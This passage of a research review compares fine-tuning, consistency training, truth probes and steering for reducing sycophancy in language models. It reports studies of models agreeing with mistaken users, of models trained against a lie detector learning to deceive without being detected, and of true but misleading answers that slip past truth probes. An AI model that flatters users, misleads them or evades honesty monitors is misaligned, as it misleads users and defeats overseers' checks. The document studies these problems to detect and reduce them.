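The flips also did not make the model more truthful. In a set of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy under the instruction to lie fell from 40% to 33%. Removing part of the signal for "true" made the model say "False" more often, regardless of whether the statement was true. A steering method can change many of a model's answers without making them more accurate, so a test has to count correct answers and not just changed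 ones.

### Penalising sycophancy in the reward

The last route uses the probe before the model reaches any users. The reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback can give a high score to a reply that flatters the user. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a probe inside the reward model and subtracted its reading from the reward:

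new reward = *R* − *λS*

The new reward is *R* − *λS*, where *R* is the original reward, *S* is the probe's sycophancy score, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. *S* is the probe's total before it is converted to a number between 0 and 1, so it is positive for sycophantic replies and negative for others. Suppose the reply "You're right, it's Sydney" has a reward of 3 and a sycophancy score of 2, while "It's actually Canberra" has a reward of 2.5 and a score of −1. With *λ* = 0.5, the new rewards are 2 and 3, so the Canberra reply now has the higher reward.

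In their main experiment, Papadatos and Freedman set *λ* so that, across different replies to the same request, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward. They then asked OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model, for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user really liked or really disliked each one. They measured sycophancy by how much more positive the feedback was when the model was told the user liked the poem.

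The researchers generated up to 32 replies to each request and kept the one with the highest reward, rather than training the model on the new reward. This takes less compute than training and still shows what a reward encourages. Choosing from more replies made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the new one.

This shows only that the penalty favours better replies among those the model already writes. Training against the penalty for thousands of steps could change how the model writes, and the experiment didn't test that. The experiment was also about opinions of poems, where the model errs by letting the user's taste change its verdict. On factual questions, the probe would have to distinguish giving in to a user from agreeing with one who is right. If it only detected agreement, the penalty would teach the model to disagree even with users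 who are right.

#### When training against a detector backfires

A model trained to lower a probe's score can either stop saying false things or say them in a way the probe doesn't detect. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that either can happen.

In one study, simulated raters preferred a deceptive reply to a truthful one unless a detector, a linear probe on the model's activations, alerted them to the lie. The detector affected only the labels in the training data. Lies that it missed still earned the highest reward, so the incentive to deceive remained. Some of the trained models became mostly honest, and others mostly deceived users without triggering the detector.

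Four conditions favour honesty, according to Cundy and Gleave:

- The detector catches nearly all lies of the relevant kind (they suggest more than 90%), so that few undetected lies earn a reward.
- The model learns from a fixed set of replies instead of generating its own and keeping what scores well. This gives it fewer chances to discover what the detector misses.
- Training penalises the model heavily for moving away from an honest starting version.
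- Developers keep a separate monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the first one.

The experiments used fairly small models and one dataset, in which a lie was a statement that contradicted information in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the same conditions would be enough for much larger models, which might need fewer examples to find a detector's gaps.

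A developer can also train against a probe without intending to. If it shows raters a warning whenever the probe flags a likely lie, and then trains the next model on their ratings, the flag becomes part of the reward, much as if the developer had trained against the probe directly. The flag may have been meant only to protect the user who asked about Canberra, but the developer now needs another way to check whether the model has become more honest.

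## What knowledge and data does each need?

The methods differ in which of three things they need: correct answers to build the method from, advance knowledge of how users will mislead the model, and access to the model's weights or activations. A developer may lack any of these.

| Method | Correct answers | Form of the misleading cue | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One for every training prompt | Needed, because the training prompts contain it | Weights, to change them |
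| Consistency training | None as targets, but the model's neutral answers must be mostly right | Needed, because a program adds it to each neutral prompt | Weights, to change them; the activation version also reads activations |
| Supervised probe | A label for each example, often a few hundred in all | Not needed for fitting, but without examples of it the probe may track the model's answer instead of the truth | Activations, to read them |
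| Unsupervised probe | None for fitting, but a few help to tell which end of the direction means "true" | Not needed for fitting, but a cue that varies between examples can become what the probe detects | Activations, to read them |
| Steering | Usually the same labels as a supervised probe | Not needed for a truth direction, but needed for a direction that targets giving in to users | Activations, to change them while the model runs |

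The column on correct answers refers to the examples a developer uses to build the method, not the questions users ask later. A developer doesn't need to know the capital of Australia to protect users who ask about it, as long as the model has learned it and the method generalizes from other questions.

A company that uses a model through an online service often receives only text, so it can't read the model's activations or steer it. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a partial workaround in *From Signals to Transfer*. They passed one model's claims through a second model whose activations they could read. Their results suggest that a probe can be useful even when it reads a different model from the one that wrote the text. However, because the probe reads only the second model's representations, it may catch a false answer such as "Sydney" but can't establish whether the first model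 was being dishonest.

### How many examples are enough?

Probes and steering vectors can work with little data. Li and colleagues mention both a "few hundred examples" and "as few as 40 samples" for Inference-Time Intervention, which probably describe the same data. They used 5% of TruthfulQA to find the directions. That is about 41 questions with about seven labelled answers each, or roughly 300 examples. They used another 5% to choose how many heads to steer and how strongly, for a total of 81 questions.

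More data added little. LLaMA-7B's combined score was 43.5% with directions from 5% of the questions (about 40) and 42.3% with directions from half of them, although the two tests used different protocols. The better-known result for Alpaca also used half the questions, so it doesn't show how well 40 questions work.

Srey and colleagues found a similar threshold for probes. They collected models' answers to questions from seven datasets, labelled each answer right or wrong, and fitted probes to predict the label. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC reached a useful level at about 128 to 256 labelled answers and improved only modestly after that. The labels are specific to one model's answers, so a developer who switches models has to collect and label the new model's answers.

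With even fewer examples, the choice of method matters a great deal. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared two ways of steering. Both replace each number *z* in an activation with *ωz* + *b*, choosing *ω* and *b* to make the activations for wrong answers resemble those for right ones. Lin-AcT, an earlier method, fits these values one layer at a time. LinEAS, their own method, fits all the layers together, so it can account for how a change in one layer affects the next. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and on MMLU, the general exam.

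| Method and number of samples | Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B, MMLU | Gemma 2 2B, TruthfulQA | Gemma 2 2B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.8 | 74.3 | 21.2 | 53.0 |
| Lin-AcT, 32 | 32.2 | 59.2 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| LinEAS, 32 | 40.1 | 73.9 | 24.2 | 52.1 |
| Lin-AcT, 1,024 | 42.6 | 73.8 | 25.7 | 51.4 |
| LinEAS, 1,024 | 39.6 | 73.9 | 23.8 | 52.4 |

With 32 samples, Lin-AcT made Qwen less truthful and cut Gemma's exam score almost to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who checked only TruthfulQA would have considered the Gemma result a success. With 1,024 samples, Lin-AcT did little damage and had the highest TruthfulQA score on both models. LinEAS worked with 32 samples and gained nothing from more.

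None of these experiments included a user who argues for a wrong answer. A direction that targets sycophancy may take more data to find. Kelkar and colleagues built theirs from about 2,000 pairs of answers. Aamir and Bin Adil saw one in a pilot with 52 conversations, but it disappeared when they tested it on new questions.

Fine-tuning doesn't always need vastly more data than probing. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered under a jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. Hu and colleagues got useful results on false premises with 256 pairs of questions and better results with 1,187.

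### How much smaller is a probe?

Suppose a model's activations have 8,192 numbers each. A linear probe has one coefficient for each number plus a constant, so it has 8,193 parameters. LoRA with a rank of 16, applied to a single 8,192 by 8,192 block of weights, trains one matrix of 8,192 by 16 and another of 16 by 8,192:

2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters

Applied to one block, LoRA trains about 32 times as many parameters as the probe has, but only 0.4% as many as the block's 67 million weights. Developers usually apply LoRA to many blocks at once. With four blocks of this size in each of 80 layers, it would train about 84 million parameters.

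A method with more parameters has more ways to fit a small dataset without learning anything that holds for new examples. A LoRA trained on 100 questions about capitals could memorise the 100 answers and produce "Canberra" without learning to disregard a user's mistaken claim.

But a probe is also large compared with its data, so it can fit a few hundred activations without learning anything about truth. To limit this, Srey and colleagues stopped training when AUROC on separate examples no longer improved.

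The count also makes LoRA's disadvantage look larger than it is. The matrices LoRA adds normally have a product of zero at the start, so the model begins with all its existing abilities and training may need to change its behaviour only slightly. Each example can also carry more information, because fine-tuning on a written reply provides a correction at every token, while a probe gets only one label per statement.

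An experiment on toxic language shows that a method with more parameters can do well on very little data. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a LoRA with 1.26 million parameters on Qwen-7B, using the same 32 samples as LinEAS, which had about 200,000 parameters. On the harder of two tests, LoRA reduced the share of toxic replies from 25.2% to 6.6%, while LinEAS reduced it to 15.4%. Both kept the MMLU score within a point of its original value.

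Rodríguez and colleagues deliberately gave LoRA an unfair advantage in that experiment. They trained it using reinforcement learning, with rewards from the same classifier that scored the final test, so the model received feedback on the replies it generated as well as on the 32 samples. Training took 5,940 seconds, compared with 564 for LinEAS and 4 for a version of Inference-Time Intervention.

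The parameter count therefore helps estimate how much compute a method needs and how likely it is to memorise a small dataset, but it doesn't show which method makes a model more truthful. Determining that requires a test in which both methods get the same examples.

### What does it cost to remove the labels?

Consistency training uses the model's own neutral answers as targets, so if the model gets 20 out of 100 neutral questions wrong, it trains on 20 wrong targets. Wei and colleagues used labels to filter out such questions. Irpan and colleagues list the lack of this filter among the features that distinguish their method.

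Their sycophancy training also depended partly on labels, because the user they added to each question always preferred a wrong option, and a program can't reliably pick one without an answer key. A developer with no key could make the user prefer any option other than the model's neutral answer. On four-choice questions, that user would be right on about a third of the 20 in 100 that the model gets wrong. In those roughly seven cases, the training would teach the model to reject a correct suggestion and keep its own mistake.

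#### Why an unsupervised probe may find something else

Training a probe without labels causes a different problem, which is that the probe may learn a property other than truth. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the assumption that few other properties would give consistent scores to a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can give consistent scores.

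Let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text a score of *p₊* = *h* and the "No" text a score of *p₋* = 1 − *h*. Both parts of the CCS loss are zero:

consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

The probe's answer is the average of *p₊* and 1 − *p₋*, which is *h*. It therefore answers "Yes" to both "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", because each question has six words. No probe can have a lower loss, even though this one's answers don't depend on geography.

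A second theorem extends the point to probes that are less than certain. Swapping scores of 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that, with a slightly corrected loss, the swap can apply to some questions and not others. So for every possible set of answers, any probe has a counterpart that gives those answers and has the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to count words from the activations. In practice, the property a probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tried making a different property prominent.

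Researchers gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. The other two methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with its random starting values, and from many of them it identified the word perfectly.

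The next experiment is much closer to a misleading prompt. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, and had her call each review positive or negative at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A plot of the activations showed two main groups, one for each opinion, with the positive and negative reviews forming smaller groups inside them. The activations still contained information about whether each review was positive, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

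A model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract. Its results were similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times and added that the reader surely agreed. But subtler cues could also work. In one test on Chinchilla, every prompt described Alice's general views in the same words and never gave her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict what she would say.

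Fitting an unsupervised probe on neutral prompts avoids the distraction of a user's opinion, but other prominent properties may still distract the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* partly addresses this by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which removes differences such as whether a prompt contains "Banana" or "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues expect a harder problem to persist in future methods. A probe may find the beliefs of a character in the text rather than the model's knowledge, since both can be perfectly consistent.

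Li and colleagues' steering results give some idea of how much labels help. Steering LLaMA-7B along a CCS direction raised its combined score by 2.9 points, while steering along the difference between the labelled averages raised it by 11.8. Even the CCS version needed some labels, because Li and colleagues used them to pair one true answer with one false answer to each question, and then to decide which way to steer.

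### Do the quality of the labels and the wording of the prompt matter?

A few hundred labels help only if they are correct. A program can easily mark exact answers such as "yes" or "B", but free-form replies are harder. A quick method called ROUGE counts the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra, Australia", the wrong reply "Sydney, Australia" shares one of its two words, while the correct reply "It's Canberra, not Sydney as many people think" shares one of its eight, so the wrong reply can score higher.

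Srey and colleagues fitted probes for Qwen3-8B using labels from ROUGE, from AlignScore (a model trained to judge whether texts agree factually) and from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acting as a judge. The judge's labels consistently produced the best probes. However, the study treats those labels as the truth, so some of the advantage may reflect agreement with the judge rather than with the facts. People who checked the labels agreed with most but not all of them. If the model repeated a popular misconception and the judge marked it correct, the probe would also learn to treat it as true.

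The prompt affects how well a probe works because it changes the activations that the probe reads. Srey and colleagues asked models to answer directly, to give one sentence of reasoning first, or to reason at length. Asking for reasoning didn't make the answers less accurate, but probes were usually worst at separating right answers from wrong ones after a single sentence of reasoning. They did better after longer reasoning, occasionally as well as or better than with direct answers. Srey and colleagues suggest that a short explanation adds stock phrases without much information about whether the answer is correct, and recommend direct answers as the default for fitting probes.

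That advice is hard to follow with misleading prompts. When a user pushes back, a model often apologises or explains itself before answering, so a developer who fits a probe on the single word "Canberra" should also check it on the longer replies that users would see. Srey and colleagues didn't test multi-turn conversations.

### Can either method supply a missing fact?

A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital even when the prompt is neutral lacks the knowledge that both methods rely on. A developer could try to add it by fine-tuning on "Canberra", but the evidence suggests that this is a slow and risky way to teach facts.

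*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) divided training examples into known ones, which the model already had the knowledge to answer, and unknown ones, which it didn't. When the two were mixed equally, the model learned the unknown examples substantially more slowly. As it learned them, it became more prone to hallucinate, meaning to state falsehoods that conflict with its earlier knowledge, and this tendency rose linearly with the number of unknown examples learned. Filtering out the unknown examples reduced the harm. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use facts it already has.

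Later work found that fine-tuning on new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on facts about one set of individuals and then fine-tuned them on another set. The models quickly became less accurate about the original individuals but took many steps to learn the new facts. Data replay, which Hu and colleagues used against over-correction, mixes some of the old facts back into the training. Here it only partly prevented the loss.

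*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two possible explanations of how the errors arise. One is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a model that has just learned an unfamiliar name may produce it in reply to other questions. The other is that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it lacks the knowledge to answer, it imitates the replies it learned for unfamiliar examples in training. If those replies were confident, its answer may be too.

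The imitation account matters most for training against sycophancy. Suppose the training data include many questions the model can't answer, each asked by a mistaken user and paired with a target that firmly states the right answer. The model could learn to contradict users firmly on subjects it knows nothing about. If the developer keeps those questions, a target that admits uncertainty might be safer.

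In these experiments, the harm grew with the amount of material the model didn't already know, so a handful of corrections in a large dataset may do little damage. But a developer with thousands of missing facts to supply would do better to put them in the prompt or give the model a search tool.

A probe can't supply missing facts, because it can only combine information that the activations already contain. Training a probe on the labelled statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" may teach it to give that statement a high score, but this doesn't help with other capitals the model doesn't know. Without that label, the probe would at best give "Canberra" and "Sydney" similar, middling scores. A program could then say that the answer is uncertain or look it up, but only if the probe is well calibrated on questions the model can't answer.

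## How well does each carry over to other kinds of question?

A developer can't train on every question users will ask, so both remedies have to work on questions unlike the ones used to build them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, or fits a probe, using statements and questions about capital cities. Later questions can differ from those in three ways:

- Topic: a user asks about chemistry instead of capitals.
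- Format: the model has to answer freely, choose between lettered options or check a sum, instead of marking a statement true or false.
- Cue: a user replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer, instead of stating a mistaken belief beforehand.

Both methods usually carry over to new topics but do much worse with new cues. Results for new formats fall in between, though researchers have tested these far more on probes than on fine-tuned models. Many tests change two or all three at once, which makes a poor result hard to interpret.

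### Probes on negations, exams and trivia

Fu and colleagues fitted probes on five topics and found them almost perfectly accurate on a sixth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the form of the statement rather than the topic. They fitted probes on short factual statements, like "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and tested them on negated ones, like "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". A probe that only detected a familiar pairing of city and country would get the negated statements backwards.

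The probes did better on more capable models. They failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models don't represent truth consistently, in which case a more sophisticated probe wouldn't help. However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold.

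By the same standard, probes fitted on plain statements in Llama-3.1-8B carried over to sentences joined by "and" or "or", to MMLU, to short-answer trivia questions, and to questions about a passage in the prompt. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. This may be because the model has learned the facts in the plain statements, so their labels match what it represents.

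A filtering experiment gives a better idea of how useful such a probe is. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of them were correct. Keeping only the answers that the probe scored above 0.5 raised the share of correct answers to 64%. Out of every 100 answers, the probe discarded about 16 wrong ones and 4 right ones, but let 29 wrong ones through.

Bao and colleagues also put five worked examples before each MMLU question. Making three of them wrong had almost no effect on the probes. The wrong examples were a mild misleading cue, because they concerned other questions and nobody argued for a wrong answer to the question being asked.

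### Questions that take several steps

Probes have more trouble when the model has to work something out. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject fixed and made the task harder. Their simplest statements placed one city in a country, while harder ones claimed, for example, that exactly two cities in a list of five were in Germany. They also used arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

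In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on the simplest statements carried over well to negations and to pairs of facts, but poorly to counting. Probes fitted on a harder task also carried over poorly to longer versions of it. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information about the longer lists that the first probe missed. Similarly, a probe fitted on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

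Longer statements may be harder for reasons unrelated to counting, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check how often the models themselves could do the tasks. Some of the failures may therefore come from the models' limited ability rather than from the probes.

The choice of layer also matters more than a test on familiar statements suggests. Probes fitted on the simplest statements were already nearly perfect at layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly in reverse, and they ranked both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. A developer who tested only affirmative statements could easily choose an earlier layer.

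Some statements can't be classified as true or false from what a model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) includes statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with only two categories has to label this true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods didn't provide a direction that transferred reliably, and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly. Their probe adds a third category, "neither", which would let a program treat a question outside the model's knowledge differently from a false answer.

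### Changing the wording around a statement

The activation a statement produces also depends on the surrounding prompt. Poulis and colleagues fitted one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost unrelated in the early and middle layers, and at some layers the probes fitted on bare statements performed much worse when the question was added. The question could also help probes carry over, as those fitted on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without it but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

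Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much wording matters for a different property, whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. He built difference-of-means directions from 36 pairs of prompts wrapped around identical tasks. One prompt in each pair announced a test, and the other suggested ordinary use. Two directions from the same pair, but from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37.

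Researchers often build truth directions by the same method, so the warning probably applies to them too. If a developer fits a probe with one prompt and checks it on more statements in that prompt, the direction will look extremely stable. The developer won't see that it depends on wording until they change the prompt.

### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how probes transfer. It proposes that a model has many truth directions. Some work for nearly every kind of statement, some for several kinds, and some for only one.

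They began with five types of truth:

| Type | A true example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling the jury the correct information is not wrong |

They then built a set of sycophantic answers in three steps:

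1. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model, questions from the science, mathematics and medical parts of MMLU, and took its choices as its beliefs.
2. They asked each question again with one of four invented biographies, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who says which option they believe is right.
3. They kept the cases where the model dropped its original choice for the user's. They paired each one with a case where the same expert suggested the model's original choice and the model gave that answer.

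The model agrees with the user in both halves of every pair, so a probe has to detect whether the answer is the one the model gave when nobody influenced it, not just whether the model agrees. Keeping only questions where that original answer was correct made little difference to the results.

Probes fitted on any one of the five types worked well on the other four, but their AUROC on the sycophantic answers was only about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted on sycophantic answers also transferred poorly, reaching 0.60 on definitional truths. Yet a probe fitted and tested on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95, so the activations clearly differ between the two halves of each pair.

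The user's influence may not explain the whole drop, because the test also changes the form of the answers and the kind of question. The probes were trained on complete statements such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", but tested on replies that named a lettered option on a science exam. Some exam questions also require calculation, which Poulis and colleagues found difficult for probes. Bao and colleagues' results on MMLU suggest that the format alone doesn't prevent transfer, although they come from a smaller model. Testing the same probes on the same exam questions without the biographies would show how much of the drop the user causes.

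Ying and colleagues also tested statements that follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labelled the true statements as lies here, because the user expects falsehoods. A probe that tracks literal truth should therefore score well below 0.5. A score near 0.5 means that the probe tracks neither literal truth nor the user's expectation very well.

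#### Measuring how similar two probes are

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' coefficients. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats every number in the activation as equally important. Their activations had 8,192 numbers but varied along fewer than 100 directions, so most of the coefficients had little influence on the scores. They therefore used a weighted version, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

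similarity = (*w*ₐ·*Σw*ᵦ) ÷ (√(*w*ₐ·*Σw*ₐ) × √(*w*ᵦ·*Σw*ᵦ))

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the coefficients of the two probes, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 0.01. If two probes have coefficients (1, 3) and (1, −3), their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their variance-weighted similarity is (9 − 0.09) ÷ (9 + 0.09) = 0.98, because their coefficients differ only on the second number, which is almost constant.

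A straight line through the weighted similarities accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If one probe ranks those examples almost perfectly and another gives similar scores, the second will usually rank them well too.

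A developer can't use the measure to predict whether a probe will handle a new cue, because calculating it requires a second probe fitted on labelled examples of that cue. But it does show that ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading, so the low similarities that Poulis et al. and Noël report don't by themselves prove that their probes would give different results in practice.

#### What post-training may change

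A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't gone through post-training, the instruction tuning and human-feedback training that turn it into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models using probes fitted on four of their truth types, leaving out the ethical one. On sycophantic answers, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

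Post-training may move sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in the model's activations, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. For example, training that rewards agreement could lead the model to treat "give the answer this user wants" as a separate task from stating something false. A probe fitted on ordinary falsehoods would then pick up a weaker signal when the model tells a professor what the professor already believes.

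The comparison doesn't show that the change in activations causes the behaviour, since nobody altered the activations to see whether sycophancy changed. Transfer was also fairly weak in the base models. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between base and chat versions appeared only with a larger penalty on the probe's coefficients.

Even the premise that post-training makes models more sycophantic is uncertain. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes the mixed findings partly to how researchers measure the effect. A model may change its answer more often because users influence it more, or because it held its answer less firmly to begin with. Post-training changes how firmly a model holds its answer far more than it changes how much users influence it.

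#### Fitting one probe on everything

Ying and colleagues fitted a single probe on all their datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as a probe fitted on that dataset alone, including on sycophantic answers. A general truth direction therefore existed, even though none of the narrower probes had found it.

For example, suppose that being true adds (1, 2) to the activation for plain facts and (1, −0.5) for answers given to a user with an opinion. A probe fitted on plain facts has *w* = (1, 2). It separates true from false well for plain facts (1 + 4 = 5) but not at all for the other answers (1 − 1 = 0). Averaging the two vectors gives *w* = (1, 0.75), which works for both (2.5 and about 0.6).

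This doesn't show that a broadly trained probe will handle a cue it has never seen, because the combined probe was trained on labelled examples of sycophantic answers and tested on new examples of the same kind. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, and Junteng Liu and colleagues earlier found that training on more than 40 datasets helped, but both approaches can still leave some cues uncovered.

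The general direction also worked poorly for steering. On factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth improved the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction lowered those odds by about 7%, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy lowered them even more.

### True answers that mislead

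If a user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital asks a model to name the capital, the model could reply, "Sydney is Australia's largest and best-known city." Even a perfect truth probe would not flag this answer, because it is true, but it leaves the user more convinced that Sydney is the capital.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested how often models mislead without lying, using 97 questions that each had an honest answer, a false answer and a true but misleading one. When he told models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the true but misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, fewer than chance would give.

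He then fitted probes on thousands of true and false statements and checked which of the prepared answers the probes flagged as false. He fitted one version on bare statements and another on the same statements placed after a question, as in a conversation.

| Model and fitting data | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
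| Llama, dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

The probes fitted on bare statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Those fitted on dialogue caught more and flagged fewer honest answers, probably because a probe fitted on questions with their answers can learn to detect whether a reply answers the question correctly, which a true but evasive reply does not. The Mistral figures deserve less weight because its probes were only 61% to 66% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

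A developer who wants to catch evasive answers should therefore fit the probe on conversations. This is easy to do, but the probe then detects more than falsehood, so its flags need more careful interpretation.

### Fine-tuned models and unfamiliar cues

Fine-tuning also carries over to new topics fairly well. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual claims and found that they agreed with users less on opinion questions and false sums. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that models trained to resist users on one set of science questions also resisted them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. These tests varied the subject more than the type of pressure.

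In tests of models that read images as well as text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that the form of pressure affected sycophancy more than its strength. Appeals to authority caused more sycophancy than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure caused more over several turns. A model trained only to resist appeals to authority may therefore be poorly prepared for repeated social pressure.

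*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) most directly tests cues absent from training. It applies four kinds of consistency training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two are the output and activation versions that Irpan and colleagues compared. The third matches the model's attention patterns under the neutral and misleading prompts, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer about as often as it would without the suggestion.

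The models were trained on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with one cue, a suggested answer. The test added five cues that weren't in the training data, including an earlier answer planted in the conversation, an argument for a wrong option and worked examples with wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a cue changed a model's answer from the correct one to the wrong one that the cue favoured.

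All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue. On Gemma, the output version and reinforcement learning removed at least three quarters of it, and the other two removed about half. The methods had less effect on the five new cues, and on Llama the output version had almost none. Reinforcement learning transferred best, but on Gemma much of its lead came from a tendency to choose option D, which makes a model look resistant to any cue that names another letter.

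#### Moving the same cue

The training carried over poorly even to familiar suggestions when they appeared in a new position. In training, the suggestion always came before the question, as in "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" When it came at the end of the prompt instead, the activation and attention versions removed less than a tenth of its effect, and the output version made Llama more suggestible than it was before training.

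Cues near the end might influence the model more, so Gupta and colleagues also compared cues that had influenced the untrained model about equally. On Llama, the activation version still removed 82% of the effect for cues before the answer options but only 17% for cues after them.

Training the output version with cues in several positions made it work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved the improvement for cues at the beginning. A developer who varies the cue positions may need more data or longer training to keep the original benefit.

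#### Cues that name the right answer

Gupta and colleagues also tested for over-correction, which Irpan and colleagues hadn't measured. On questions the models had answered wrongly, they suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

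They tried to fix this by using correct labels to choose the output version's targets, so that the model would learn to accept correct suggestions. This mostly weakened the training and left the models no better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. In small models that answer with a single letter, consistency training seems to teach a general distrust of suggestions.

The models' internals fit that explanation. A few attention heads carry the influence of a cue to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values under the neutral prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the effect of cues on the answer, but an unfamiliar cue could still affect it through these heads.

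#### From letters to open answers

The evidence on formats is thinner. Gupta and colleagues used only lettered answers, and even there, inferring the answer from the model's first token instead of reading what it wrote changed the result on up to a fifth of prompts. We can't assume that a model trained to choose "(B) Canberra" will also correct a user in the middle of a long explanation.

Researchers would have to apply the same pressure across several formats to measure that transfer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) has a suitable design that combines nine kinds of follow-up with free replies, yes-or-no questions and lettered choices.

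### Why fixing one kind of sycophancy may leave another

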